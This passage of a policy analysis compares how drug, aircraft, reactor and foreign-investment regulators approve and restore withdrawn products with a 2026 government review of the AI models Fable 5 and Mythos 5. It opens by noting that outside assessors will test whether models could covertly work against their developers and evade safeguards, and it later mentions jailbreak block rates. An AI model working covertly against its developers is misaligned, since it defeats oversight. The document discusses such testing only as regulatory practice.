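OpenAI has already signed up four outside assessors, partly to meet its commitments under the Accord. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will study alignment and monitoring in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models while they are still in training. Depending on what they need, the assessors can see source code, training data and unfinished versions of models.

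The public could learn more from these four organisations than from the government's review. OpenAI mentions public reports, and Goodfire plans to publish what it finds, although its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. But OpenAI arranged the assessments of itself, and Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers. Under the milestones announced in December, no release depends on an auditor's verdict, so a company could launch a model the day after receiving a damning report.

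## How does formal approval work for drugs, aircraft, reactors and foreign investments?

Section 355 of the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* forbids anyone to sell a new drug across state lines before the government has approved it, so a drug company could not launch a product after a damning report. Aircraft makers and reactor operators also need permission first. A foreign investor that closes a deal without seeking approval may have to sell what it bought.

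The officials who run these regimes use judgement, bargain with companies and keep parts of their files secret, as Commerce did in June. But they work under limits that Commerce did not face, and those limits vary considerably by sector.

### Drugs

A company applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with full reports of its studies, the drug's composition, an account of how it makes the drug, any samples the agency requests and the proposed label. It must supply "substantial evidence" that the drug works. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) quotes the statutory definition, which requires "adequate and well-controlled investigations" from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has the claimed effect.

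Controls separate a drug's effect from everything else that happens to patients. Most people with a cold recover within a couple of weeks, so a trial in which everyone takes the drug and recovers is weak evidence that the drug works. Giving half of them a placebo could show whether the drug made a difference.

The company also has to show that the drug is safe. Because all drugs have adverse effects, the FDA considers a drug safe if its benefits outweigh its risks for the use on the label. A riskier drug needs a larger or more certain benefit. Officials reviewing Fable 5 faced a similar problem, since no model is jailbreak-proof, but weighing benefits against risks was harder for them because people use a general-purpose model for almost anything, rather than for a disease named on a label.

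Drug companies also negotiate with the FDA, often years before they apply. If a company makes a reasonable written request, the agency must meet with it to discuss the design and size of its main trials. The agency puts any agreement in writing and adds it to the administrative record. Once testing begins, the FDA can depart from the agreement only if the company consents in writing, or if the director of the reviewing division makes a written finding of a substantial scientific issue essential to judging safety or effectiveness. Anthropic, by contrast, was discussing tests with officials while its models were already off the market.

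The FDA has 180 days by statute to approve an application or offer the company a hearing, though the two can agree on a longer period. In practice, the agency works to goals it negotiates with industry under a user-fee programme. For a novel drug, the usual goal is ten months, or six for a priority review, counted from the end of a 60-day check that the file is complete. If the FDA misses the goal, the company still can't sell the drug without approval.

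For difficult cases, the FDA often consults an advisory committee of outside experts, who usually meet and vote in public. It doesn't have to follow their advice. In 2021 it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after a large majority of the committee had voted that the evidence for it was inadequate, and three members then resigned. The approval was controversial partly because outsiders could see that the agency had overruled its advisers.

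If the FDA will not approve an application as it stands, it sends a complete response letter listing the deficiencies. The company can fix them and resubmit, withdraw, or ask for a hearing. It must request the hearing within 30 days of the formal notice, and the hearing must normally begin within another 90 days. The company can challenge a final refusal in a federal appeals court. The FDA must also base a refusal on published grounds. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) lists several, including too little information to judge safety, a lack of substantial evidence, a misleading label and an untrue statement of a material fact.

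Until recently, the public rarely saw these letters unless the FDA later approved the drug. According to HealthDay's *FDA Publishes Full Texts of Response Letters to Drug Applications*, a 2015 FDA study found that companies' public announcements left out 85 percent of the agency's safety and efficacy concerns. When the FDA had called for a new trial, companies did not disclose it 40 percent of the time.

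In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 of its drug rejection letters. That September it released 89 more and promised to publish new ones promptly, with trade secrets removed. One lawyer told Regulatory Focus that this might break the agency's own disclosure rules (*FDA to publish CRLs promptly as drugs are rejected*). Drug review was quite secretive until last year, and the effects of that secrecy are a good reason to be cautious about Anthropic's account of what CAISI thought of its safeguards.

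The FDA can also change how much evidence it expects without a change in the law. In February 2026 its commissioner, Marty Makary, and a senior colleague, Vinay Prasad, announced that one good trial plus confirmatory evidence would now be enough by default. The agency had customarily expected two trials. They announced this in a medical journal rather than an official policy document, European Pharmaceutical Review reported. Former senior officials criticised how the two had developed and announced the policy, according to *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026).

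The statute already let the FDA accept a single trial with confirmatory evidence, so the two men were using discretion that Congress had given the agency. They could not have dropped the requirement for a controlled study. The FDA followed up four months later, in June, with draft guidance and took public comments until September 22, according to King & Spalding (2026).

### Aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate. According to eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*, the applicant must show that the design meets the published airworthiness rules in force on the date of application and any special conditions the FAA sets. The airworthiness rules run to hundreds of pages, including requirements for how much load a wing must bear and how the aircraft must climb after an engine fails.

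Fixing the rules at the date of application protects a manufacturer from officials who change their minds halfway through. But an application for a large airliner normally lasts five years, according to the text reprinted by ARSA (2024), a trade association for aircraft repair firms. A manufacturer that takes longer may have to meet newer rules. The FAA has no comparable deadline for its own decision.

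Even with such detailed rules, the FAA has room for judgement. The rule's text in ARSA's training material allows the FAA to accept a design that doesn't meet a specific requirement if other features provide "an equivalent level of safety". It also requires the FAA to find that nothing about the aircraft makes it unsafe, so a design could meet every specific requirement and still be rejected.

The FAA can also certify aircraft so unusual that no standard exists for them. It can apply the parts of existing standards that suit the design, or write new criteria that it finds provide the same level of safety. It has done this for electric air taxis, publishing proposed criteria for comment before settling them. This may be the most useful precedent for frontier models, because it lets a regulator set a standard for one new product without waiting for an industry-wide code. But the FAA's engineers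 start with a century of knowledge about why aircraft crash, and nobody knows nearly as much about how language models fail.

Aircraft manufacturers do most of the testing. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires each applicant to carry out the inspections and tests needed to determine compliance. The Code's *Compliance with applicable requirements* (2024) also requires the applicant to show the FAA how it has complied and to sign a statement certifying that it has. The FAA authorises some of the manufacturer's own employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf, because it has too few engineers to check everything.

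Delegation went badly wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX. During development, Boeing gave a piece of flight-control software more power to push the nose down, and FAA engineers did not fully understand the change when the agency certified the aircraft in 2017. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Congress then tightened the FAA's supervision of delegated work but did not abolish delegation.

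Formal regulators therefore normally rely on a company's own tests, and Anthropic's 99% figure is not suspect merely because Anthropic produced it. However, an aircraft maker tests against rules it did not write and signs for the results, and the FAA can demand the underlying data. The agency publishes a data sheet for each approved type that lists its operating limits and the rules it met, but most test results stay private. If the FAA denies approval, the company can ask a federal appeals court to review the decision.

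### Reactors

To license a nuclear power plant, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must find "reasonable assurance" that the plant will adequately protect public health and safety. Both "reasonable assurance" and adequate protection are imprecise terms, which the commission makes concrete through technical regulations and long safety reports. In these reports, the applicant describes the plant and analyses what would happen if, for example, a cooling pipe broke. NRC engineers send questions, the applicant answers, and most of the exchange goes into a public archive, except for security details and trade secrets.

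Reactor licensing lets outsiders intervene to an unusual degree. The Atomic Energy Act, as quoted in *Citizens Awareness v. NRC*, requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to hold a hearing on a licence at the request of "any person whose interest may be affected", and to admit that person as a party. A family living near the site can therefore challenge the utility's evidence. In June, neither the businesses that had built products on Fable 5 nor the security specialists who wrote to the administration had an equivalent right.

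Neighbours' right to a hearing is limited. Many newer projects use a combined licence, which covers both building and running the plant and lists acceptance criteria that the finished plant must meet. Before the plant starts up, neighbours have 60 days to ask for a hearing on whether it meets these criteria. Under the U.S. Code's *Hearings and judicial review*, they must show at the outset that the plant has failed or will fail a particular criterion and explain the specific danger that follows, which few families could do without an engineer and a lawyer.

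Courts have also had to stop the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) from limiting the right to a hearing. Under the older procedure, a plant needs one licence to build and another to operate, and a hearing on the operating licence covers matters such as whether emergency plans are adequate, according to an appeals court ruling published by Justia. In the early 1980s the NRC wanted to keep the results of emergency exercises out of these hearings. A federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could not license a plant before holding a hearing on those results if someone asked for one, according to Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1984).

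People also argued for years over how closely the hearing had to resemble a trial. An NRC paper points out that the key section of the law provides only for "a hearing" and does not mention a formal record. It adds that people's views on good policy seem to have influenced how they read the law. Some experts think there are still too many hearings. *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* (Bowen, Ponangi and Burns, 2023) reconsiders a hearing that Congress made mandatory in 1957, which the commission holds even when nobody objects to the plant.

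The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reviews have often taken years. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to set binding deadlines, including 18 months for a decision on building and operating a new reactor. Even that deadline is about 30 times as long as Fable 5's 18-day review.

### Foreign investments

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) resembles the AI reviews more closely than the three agencies above do. Officials from the Treasury, Commerce, Defense and other departments sit on the committee and decide whether a foreign purchase of an American business threatens national security. The committee works in secret and settles many of its hardest cases by negotiation.

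Most CFIUS filings are voluntary. Investors file because a cleared deal gets a "safe harbor", which means the government will not reopen it unless, for example, it discovers a material misstatement or a serious breach of an agreement. If they don't file, CFIUS can start a review itself, even after the deal has closed. Anthropic got no comparable protection on June 30, since Lutnick kept the power to restore the controls if circumstances changed.

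According to its report for 2025, CFIUS has 45 days for a first review and up to 45 more for an investigation. If it refers the deal to the president, he has 15 days to decide and must announce the decision publicly. In 2025 the committee cleared 67 percent of cases in the 45-day first review, not counting days when government funding had lapsed. Those lapses paused the deadlines for active cases for more than 120 days in total.

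The deadlines are also flexible, because parties that run out of time can ask to withdraw their notice and file a new one, which restarts the deadlines. Parties withdrew 61 notices in 2025 and refiled 51 of them, mostly to gain time to consider the committee's terms. An investor could refuse to refile and insist on a decision, but it would risk rejection.

The terms go into a mitigation agreement, a contract in which the parties promise to reduce the security risk. CFIUS reached such agreements for 15 of the notices it cleared in 2025, about 7 percent of all notices that year. Typical agreements require the company to keep certain data or equipment in the United States, restrict who can enter a building, or appoint a government-approved security officer. At least one agency monitors each agreement and may inspect the premises, demand reports or require an outside audit. In 2024 CFIUS imposed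 five civil penalties and made 79 compliance visits, according to Wiley Rein's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report*.

Anthropic's June promises look rather like a mitigation agreement without the enforcement clauses, since they name no monitor and give no inspection rights. Covington's *Overview and Key Takeaways from CFIUS 2024 Annual Report* (2025) reports that the administration said in 2025 that it wanted simpler terms with foreign investors and fewer complex, open-ended agreements. Yet a year later it accepted open-ended promises from an American company.

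CFIUS is in one respect more secretive than the AI reviews. With a few exceptions, the law requires it to keep confidential the information it receives and even the fact that a company has filed. But it must also report to Congress every year, so outsiders know how many notices the parties withdrew. Officials publish no such count for AI models.

### What did Ralls win?

The leading case on fair treatment in these reviews involved Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners. In March 2012, without asking for approval, Ralls bought four businesses that were developing wind farms in Oregon, in and around restricted Navy airspace. It filed a notice in June only after CFIUS told it that the Defense Department would otherwise file one, so the voluntary system already relied partly on threats.

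Ralls answered questions and gave officials a presentation. In late July CFIUS ordered Ralls to stop building, and on September 28 President Obama ordered it to sell the businesses within 90 days. Neither the president nor CFIUS showed Ralls the evidence. Ralls sued, pointing out that other foreign-owned turbines stood near the same airspace.

In *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the government had taken Ralls's property without the due process that the Constitution guarantees. The court said the government should have told Ralls what it was doing, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it reply before the president decided. Meetings with officials were not enough, because Ralls could not answer concerns that nobody had explained to it.

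Under the court's ruling, officials may still withhold classified evidence, and the statute still bars courts from reviewing the president's finding that a deal threatens national security. But national security justified withholding only the classified part of the file. The government had to give Ralls the rest, even though the court could not tell whether the company's reply would change anyone's mind.

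After the case returned to the trial court, the judge ordered the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) to disclose its unclassified material to Ralls, consider a written rebuttal and send the president an updated recommendation, according to *Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls*. The committee produced 3,487 pages in November 2014, according to vLex's copy of *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review*. The order to sell still stood then, according to Mondaq's copy of the same article.

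Anthropic was in a similar position in June. It knew of Amazon's findings, so it could guess the main complaint, but it could not know whether officials were also relying on something else, such as the suspicion about a China-linked group.

A court might still have refused to apply *Ralls*. The judges in that case stressed that Ralls already owned the wind-farm businesses outright under Oregon law. The government would have argued that the June order restricted exports, and the Supreme Court has held since 1904 that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. Anthropic could have argued that its existing customer contracts were property, since courts treat valid contracts that way. Neither argument would clearly succeed, and no judge has considered them for an AI model.

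*Ralls* could also help the next company that sues over a short-lived order. The government argued that the claims against CFIUS's own order were moot because the president had replaced it after 57 days. The court disagreed, because a case can continue if the challenged action is typically too brief for the courts to review fully and the same party could reasonably expect to face it again. As a rule of thumb, the judges counted anything under two years as too brief, and the June controls lasted 18 days. Anthropic would have had a decent argument that it could face the controls again, since Lutnick had warned the company that they could return. Legion LegalTech, as a customer, would have had a weaker one.

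### Safety cases: approval of a plan

British regulators begin their formal review of oil platforms and nuclear plants with a plan written by the company. In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. The public inquiry under Lord Cullen recommended requiring every operator to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its installation is safe enough to run.

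In the safety case, the operator describes the platform, works out what could cause a major accident and explains why its precautions are adequate. It normally has to send the safety case to the regulator at least six months before starting production, and may not operate until the regulator accepts it. The operator must then follow the safety case and review it thoroughly at least every five years. In the nuclear industry, operators write safety cases under the conditions of their site licences, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation can refuse to let a plant move to its next stage.

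The legal test is whether the operator has reduced risks to as low as reasonably practicable. The operator must take a precaution unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. If a valve costs £1 million and its expected benefit is worth £900,000, the operator will probably still have to buy it. Engineers and inspectors often disagree about these sums and negotiate, but the operator has to write down its reasoning.

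Requiring a safety case would suit AI in one way, because a regulator can ask for one without writing detailed rules for a technology it barely understands. It would also have filled a gap in the June review. Anthropic published a block rate and a list of promises, but no argument connecting them to an acceptable level of harm. In a safety case, the company would have had to explain why a 1% failure rate was tolerable, what an attacker could do with the answers that got through, and how it would notice.

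A safety case depends on someone looking hard for flaws in its argument. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the hazard. The people preparing it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. A developer that has already announced a model's launch date would face a similar temptation to assume the model is safe.

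### How much discretion is left?

The terms "substantial", "reasonable" and "equivalent" in approval standards leave the hardest judgement to officials, so the June review is not unusual just because it lacked a numerical threshold. But a drug company can compare its application with earlier approvals and, since last year, with many rejections, whereas Anthropic had no earlier decisions to compare itself with. A reactor's neighbours can also make the NRC defend its judgement in a hearing.

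CFIUS does not publish its decisions on individual deals either, and courts cannot review the merits of the president's decision. The limits on CFIUS are mostly procedural. It must meet deadlines, give Congress statistics and, since *Ralls*, show the parties the unclassified evidence. Similar requirements would not have forced Commerce to disclose how to jailbreak Fable 5.

The table covers first-time approval in the established regimes. The June review differs in that Commerce acted on models that were already on sale.

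| Feature | Drugs | Aircraft | Reactors | Foreign investments | British offshore safety cases | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Statute bans sale without approval | Aviation statute and FAA rules | Atomic Energy Act | Defense Production Act; most filings voluntary | Safety case regulations | Export control law, applied by private letter |
| Published standard | Substantial evidence; benefits outweigh risks | Detailed airworthiness rules | Reasonable assurance, plus technical rules | List of factors, no threshold | Risks as low as reasonably practicable | None |
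| Defined application | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, the safety case | No |
| Time limit | 180 days by statute; usual goals of 6 or 10 months | None for the FAA | President ordered an 18-month limit in 2025 | 45 + 45 + 15 days, but parties can refile | Operator files six months ahead | None |
| Written reasons | Letter listing deficiencies, now usually public | Public data sheet; most tests private | Largely public record | Unclassified evidence for the parties | Given to the operator | Brief letters; evaluation unpublished |
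| Appeal | Hearing, then court | Court | Hearing open to affected outsiders, then court | Court can review procedure but not the president's findings | Court can review the decision | Appeal to the head of BIS; very limited court review |
| Continuing duties | Report side effects; FDA can withdraw approval | Report failures; FAA can order repairs | Inspections and fines | Monitored agreements and fines | Follow and review the case; prosecution possible | Promises with no stated penalty; controls could return |

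## How have regulators in other sectors let a withdrawn product return?

People were already using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when Commerce intervened, so its June decision resembles a recall more than a first approval. Regulators in other sectors have also had to decide whether a withdrawn product was fit to return. Four cases are well documented: a multiple sclerosis drug, an airliner, a nuclear plant and a fleet of driverless taxis. The drug returned after 15 months and the airliner after 20, but the plant and the taxis never returned.

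### Tysabri, 2005 to 2006

Tysabri (natalizumab) treats multiple sclerosis by keeping immune cells out of the brain. In February 2005, three months after the FDA approved it, its makers suspended sales because patients in clinical trials had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a rare and often fatal brain infection. Doctors eventually confirmed three cases, and two of the patients died.

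The makers had to find out how common the infection was before anyone could weigh the drug's risks against its benefits. Investigators re-examined about 3,000 trial patients and found no cases beyond the three already known, which suggested a risk of roughly 1 in 1,000 over about 18 months of treatment. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly have been from 1 in 5,000 to almost 3 in 1,000. According to FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab*, the agency let a trial resume in February 2006 and asked an advisory committee in March whether sales should resume too.

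Before the committee met, FDA staff published comments saying that the PML risk was "not well quantified" and that they could not tell which patients should accept it, Psychiatric Times reported. After two days of hearings, all 12 members voted for the drug's return, but five opposed recommending it as a first treatment. The committee wanted mandatory patient registration and regular follow-up, and the manufacturer, Biogen Idec, drew up a programme called TOUCH to provide both.

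The FDA approved Tysabri's return on June 5, 2006, and Biogen Idec and Elan announced in late July that the drug was on sale again, according to Bionity's *Biogen Idec and Elan reintroduce TYSABR for the Treatment of Relapsing Forms* (2006). Doctors, infusion centres and patients all had to enrol in the TOUCH programme. Doctors had to check each patient three and six months after the first infusion, and every six months after that.

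The FDA acknowledged that more patients would still die after Tysabri returned, and Steven Galson, who ran its drug centre, called the return "one of the very rare cases" of its kind, according to FDAnews. The agency had decided that the benefit was worth the risk for some people with a disabling disease. Commerce has given no such public reason for accepting Fable 5's failure rate.

Through follow-up, doctors had confirmed the infection, PML, in 212 of about 100,000 patients by early 2012, a rate roughly twice the first estimate but within its range. They had also learned which patients ran the highest risk, and a blood test now helps identify them. Anthropic's promise to report significant jailbreaks could serve a similar purpose, but TOUCH specified who had to report and when. Biogen Idec could not drop the programme and keep the approval. In 2007 Congress let the FDA seek fines from companies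 that break such conditions.

### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 to 2020

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on March 13, 2019, three days after its second fatal crash, under a statute that lets the agency's head issue an immediate order in an emergency. The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020) explains that the same statute requires the agency to begin a proceeding about the emergency at once and to give it priority where practicable. The FAA could therefore act as fast as Commerce did in June, but it also had to start working towards a decision that would replace the emergency order, a duty that an is-informed letter does not create.

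Both crashes involved flight-control software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down repeatedly because of bad data from a single sensor. The FAA's published review (2020) listed seven safety issues and what Boeing had to do about each. The new software compares two sensors and shuts MCAS off for the rest of the flight if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. MCAS can act only once per incident, and its force is limited so that the pilot can counter it with the control column alone.

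The review went beyond the original fault. Boeing at first concentrated on when MCAS switched on and reset, but the FAA then looked at the wider system for trimming the aircraft. Together they found another, extremely unlikely failure in which safety would have depended on how quickly the pilots reacted, and Boeing added a monitor to catch it. Officials have published nothing to show whether they looked beyond Amazon's technique in the same way before Fable 5 returned.

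More than 40 FAA staff worked full time on the review of the Boeing 737 MAX, putting in over 60,000 hours. The agency spent only about 50 of those hours on its own flight and simulator tests, but it analysed more than 4,000 hours of testing by Boeing. Regulators abroad had the same data from Boeing and made their own findings. The European Union's regulator cleared the aircraft two months after the FAA, and China's did so about a year after the FAA.

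On August 6, 2020, the FAA published the fixes it proposed to require and invited comments. It received about 230 submissions, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020). Most came from individuals, but pilots' unions, Boeing, and relatives of people killed on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 also commented. The relatives and the British pilots' union wanted at least three sensors, because a system with two can't tell which one is wrong when they disagree. The FAA replied that the system didn't need to identify the faulty sensor, because a 737 MAX can fly and land safely without MCAS and the software could turn itself off when the sensors disagreed.

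The relatives did not get a third sensor, but they got a written reason that any engineer could check. The final directive differed only slightly from the proposal, mostly in the wording of two pilot checklists. Public comment therefore changed little of the decision, though it made the decision easier to examine.

Flyers Rights, a passengers' group, used freedom of information law to request documents the FAA had relied on, many of them Boeing's, but the D.C. Circuit ruled in June 2023 that the agency could withhold them (Tatel, 2023). The group had also challenged the aircraft's return to service and, according to Stinson's *DC Circuit is Considering Issuance of an Emergency Order*, asked on December 23, 2020, for an emergency order to stop it. American Airlines resumed passenger flights on the MAX six days later.

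The FAA's conditions for returning the 737 MAX to service were legally binding and applied to each aircraft. Before flying one again, an airline had to install the new software, separate some wiring, test the sensors and fly the aircraft without passengers. The FAA also inspected each newly built MAX individually and reviewed every US airline's training programme, according to the FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2020). An airline that skipped a repair would have broken a published federal rule, whereas the consequences of Anthropic breaking a promise depend on how Lutnick reacts.

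### San Onofre, 2012 to 2013

The nuclear case most closely resembles the AI reviews in form. Regulators and a company agreed on a plan by letter, and a restart depended on the results satisfying the regulators. An environmental group argued that this arrangement was in effect a licensing decision, and a panel of judges agreed.

The San Onofre nuclear plant, on the Californian coast, had two working reactors. Their steam generators carried hot radioactive water through thousands of thin tubes, and the heat turned clean water around them into steam that drove a turbine. The operator, Southern California Edison, replaced the generators in 2010 and 2011. Each new generator had 377 more tubes and different supports, but Edison treated them as like-for-like replacements that needed no change to its licence.

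On January 31, 2012, a tube in Unit 3 leaked and operators shut the reactor down. Unit 2 was already off for refuelling. Inspectors found that more than 150 tubes in each of Unit 3's generators had worn by rubbing against neighbouring tubes. Fast, dry steam had set the tubes vibrating in a way nobody had seen before in this type of generator. Unit 2 had the same design but much less wear.

Edison sent the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a list of things it would do before restarting. Four days later, on March 27, NRC staff recorded those commitments in a confirmatory action letter, which the agency uses to hold a company to steps it has agreed to take. Edison could not restart either reactor until the staff reviewed its work and gave permission. In October it proposed to run Unit 2 at no more than 70 percent power and to shut down within 150 days of operation to inspect the tubes.

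In June 2012, Friends of the Earth had asked for a public hearing. Affected outsiders also have a right to a hearing when an existing licence is amended. The NRC had not formally amended the licence, so the group argued that the letter and the talks that followed amounted to an amendment in practice. The commission sent the question to an Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, a panel of three administrative judges independent of the NRC's staff. The board ruled for Friends of the Earth on May 13, 2013.

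#### How the board reasoned

Edison and the NRC staff wanted the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board to consider only the four-page letter of March 27. The board agreed that the letter by itself amended nothing, but thought it had only started a process, which by then included a detailed restart plan and more than 70 staff requests for further information. The board's *Memorandum and Order* (2013) relies on an earlier appeals court ruling that "it is the substance of the NRC action that determines entitlement" to a hearing, whatever the agency calls the action.

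The board then had to decide what counts as an amendment in substance. A restart after a shutdown does not automatically count as one. Courts had ruled in the 1980s that the NRC could lift a suspension without amending the licence, even when it attached conditions or required dozens of improvements, if the plant would then run within its existing licence terms. The board therefore asked whether Edison's plan would let the company do something that its existing licence did not cover, and found three separate reasons to conclude that it would.

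1. The licence required the tubes to stay sound across the full range of normal operation, which went up to 100 percent power. By limiting itself to 70 percent, Edison in effect conceded that it couldn't meet that requirement. A voluntary restriction that looked like extra caution was evidence that the plant no longer matched its licence. A lawyer for the NRC staff had accepted at the hearing that a reduction in a reactor's maximum power would need an amendment too.
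2. The safety analysis behind the licence assumed that the design ruled out this kind of vibration. Unit 3 had shown the assumption to be false for the new generators, so nobody had yet analysed the machine that Edison proposed to run.
3. The restart was partly an experiment. Edison had a theory that lower power would stop the vibration, and it planned to run the reactor for a while, then open it up and see whether the theory was right. Earlier laboratory tests had failed to produce the vibration even when researchers tried to, so there was little experience to support the theory. NRC rules require an amendment before some kinds of test, and the board thought this was one.

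The judges also declined to wait for the staff to decide, since a hearing held after the reactor had started would be of little use to people living nearby.

Edison warned that such a ruling would discourage other companies from agreeing to confirmatory letters. This concern is serious for AI too, because a developer might promise less if each promise could lead to a hearing. The board answered that the facts were exceptional and that its rulings did not bind later boards. This answer somewhat understates the risk, since other companies' lawyers could take the ruling into account even if it was not binding.

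#### What the commission did with the ruling

Edison announced on June 7, 2013, that it would close the plant permanently, blaming uncertainty over when or whether it could restart. That day was also the deadline to ask the commission to review the ruling. The NRC staff then asked the commission to vacate the ruling, or cancel its legal effect.

The commission vacated the board's ruling on December 5. It explained that it routinely does this when a case ends before anyone can review the ruling, and that it was taking no position on whether the board was right. NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2013) adds that future parties may still cite the ruling to try to persuade a board. The chairman, Allison Macfarlane, agreed reluctantly because she worried that vacating the ruling would look like rejecting it, although nobody had reviewed its merits.

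The ruling is therefore not a precedent, but its argument is good and gives a usable test for when an informal review becomes a formal approval. The test is to compare what the company may lawfully do before and after the regulator says yes.

Commerce's letters give mixed results on that test. On June 30 Lutnick restored Anthropic's pre-June 12 freedom to supply both models, which resembles the older cases where the NRC merely lifted a suspension. His June 26 letter looks more like a licence, because it gave named organisations permission that others lacked.

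Whether Lutnick had in effect licensed Mythos 5 would have made little practical difference in June. In nuclear law, a licence amendment carries a right to a hearing, so it mattered whether San Onofre's restart plan was an amendment. Export control law gives outsiders no hearing when Commerce grants a licence, so a judge could not have ordered one even after finding that Lutnick's action amounted to a licence.

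### Cruise, 2023 to 2024

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test cars without a driver.

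KQED reported that the California DMV suspended Cruise's self-driving taxi operations because of safety concerns and because Cruise had not disclosed the full details of the collision. IoT World Today's *Cruise Self-Driving Taxi Operations Suspended in California* quotes the DMV's stated grounds, which included that the cars were "not safe for public operation" and that Cruise had "misrepresented" safety information. Both grounds came from published regulations, which also let a company demand a hearing. Cruise could still test its cars with a safety driver at the wheel.

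The publicly stated conditions for restoring the permits were about as vague as Commerce's. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) states that "there is no set time for a suspension." The department told Cruise what steps to take but did not list them in the announcement. Government Fleet quotes the department as requiring Cruise to meet the requirements "to the department's satisfaction" before it would restore the permits.

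Outsiders had no evident role in that decision, but they could press a second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, which shares authority over driverless taxis with the DMV. San Francisco had already asked the commission to make the cars meet safety requirements before they spread further, and the city repeated its objections on the day of the suspension, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023).

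California never restored Cruise's driverless permits, although the company had a software fix within weeks. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision, and its chief executive resigned the same month. A year later the company agreed to pay a $500,000 federal fine for filing a false report about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

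So the repair was probably quick, and overcoming the regulator's distrust took much longer. Officials distrusted Anthropic too, yet Fable 5 was back in under three weeks. Differences between the cases make this less surprising. A woman was badly hurt in San Francisco, and Cruise had left out facts that regulators needed. Anthropic was criticized for taking Amazon's finding too lightly, not for hiding it. It also had a promising relationship with parts of the government, which is harder to defend as a reason for a quick return.

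### The returns side by side

| Product | Time off the market | What the public could see | Who could object | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tysabri | 15 months to approval | FDA staff's doubts, the committee's hearings and vote | Anyone, at a public hearing | Restricted distribution, required for the approval |
| 737 MAX | 20 months | The FAA's review, proposed fixes and replies to critics, but not all of Boeing's data | Anyone, in written comments; passengers also went to court | Published rule covering every aircraft |
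| San Onofre | Never returned; closed after 16 months | The restart plan and much of the exchange with NRC staff | A local hearing, under a ruling later vacated | Agreed commitments, with NRC permission needed to restart |
| Cruise | Never returned; funding ended after 13 months | Grounds for suspension, but not the steps to end it | Cruise, at a hearing; the city, before another agency | Permits withheld until the DMV was satisfied |
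| Mythos 5 | 14 days for listed US organisations | Lutnick's letters, mostly through the press | No formal route before the return | Approved list at first, then promises |
| Fable 5 | 18 days under controls, back the next day | Anthropic's account of its own tests | No formal route before the return | Promises, with a threat to restore the controls |

The most obvious difference is time, but public procedure accounts for only part of it. The 737 MAX was grounded for 616 days, mostly because of engineering and testing. About a sixth of that time, 104 days, fell between the proposed fixes and the final decision. The FAA was still running pilot evaluations during that period, so public comment alone added less than 104 days. At San Onofre, too, the reactors had been shut for more than four months before anyone requested a hearing.

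### Do weeks offline cost more for software?

The case for treating AI differently is that withdrawing a hosted model cuts off all its users worldwide at once, and that frontier models age quickly. A drug is still useful after 15 months off the market, but an AI model might have a successor by then, so a review of that length could amount to a permanent ban. Even a 104-day review, the time from proposal to decision for the 737 MAX, would have kept Fable 5 unavailable for nearly six times as long as the controls lasted.

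The argument about ageing is stronger than the one about the harm a withdrawal does. Airlines had to park nearly 400 aircraft, and the grounding cost Boeing about $20 billion. The San Onofre nuclear plant could supply about 1.4 million homes. People with multiple sclerosis lost a drug that had cut relapses by about two-thirds in its main trial, and some of them had no good alternative. Fable 5's users had their work interrupted, and some had a business at risk, but Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models were still available. It is hard to see why a week without the model should generally count for more than a week without the drug.

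A product also doesn't have to stay unavailable to everyone until a long review ends. Software is unusually easy to bring back in stages, because the developer can restore access to one group of accounts at a time and remove it again if something goes wrong. Mythos 5 came back this way. Fable 5 went from no users to the general public in one step, although Commerce could have let some known customers use it earlier while it decided about everyone else.

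Regulators of physical products also use staged returns. Tysabri returned first to patients in a trial, then to registered patients. Airlines repaired the 737 MAX one aircraft at a time. Edison wanted to start one reactor at reduced power, and Cruise kept its permit for cars with a safety driver. Staged release may be easier for software, but it is hardly a reason to exempt software from public review.

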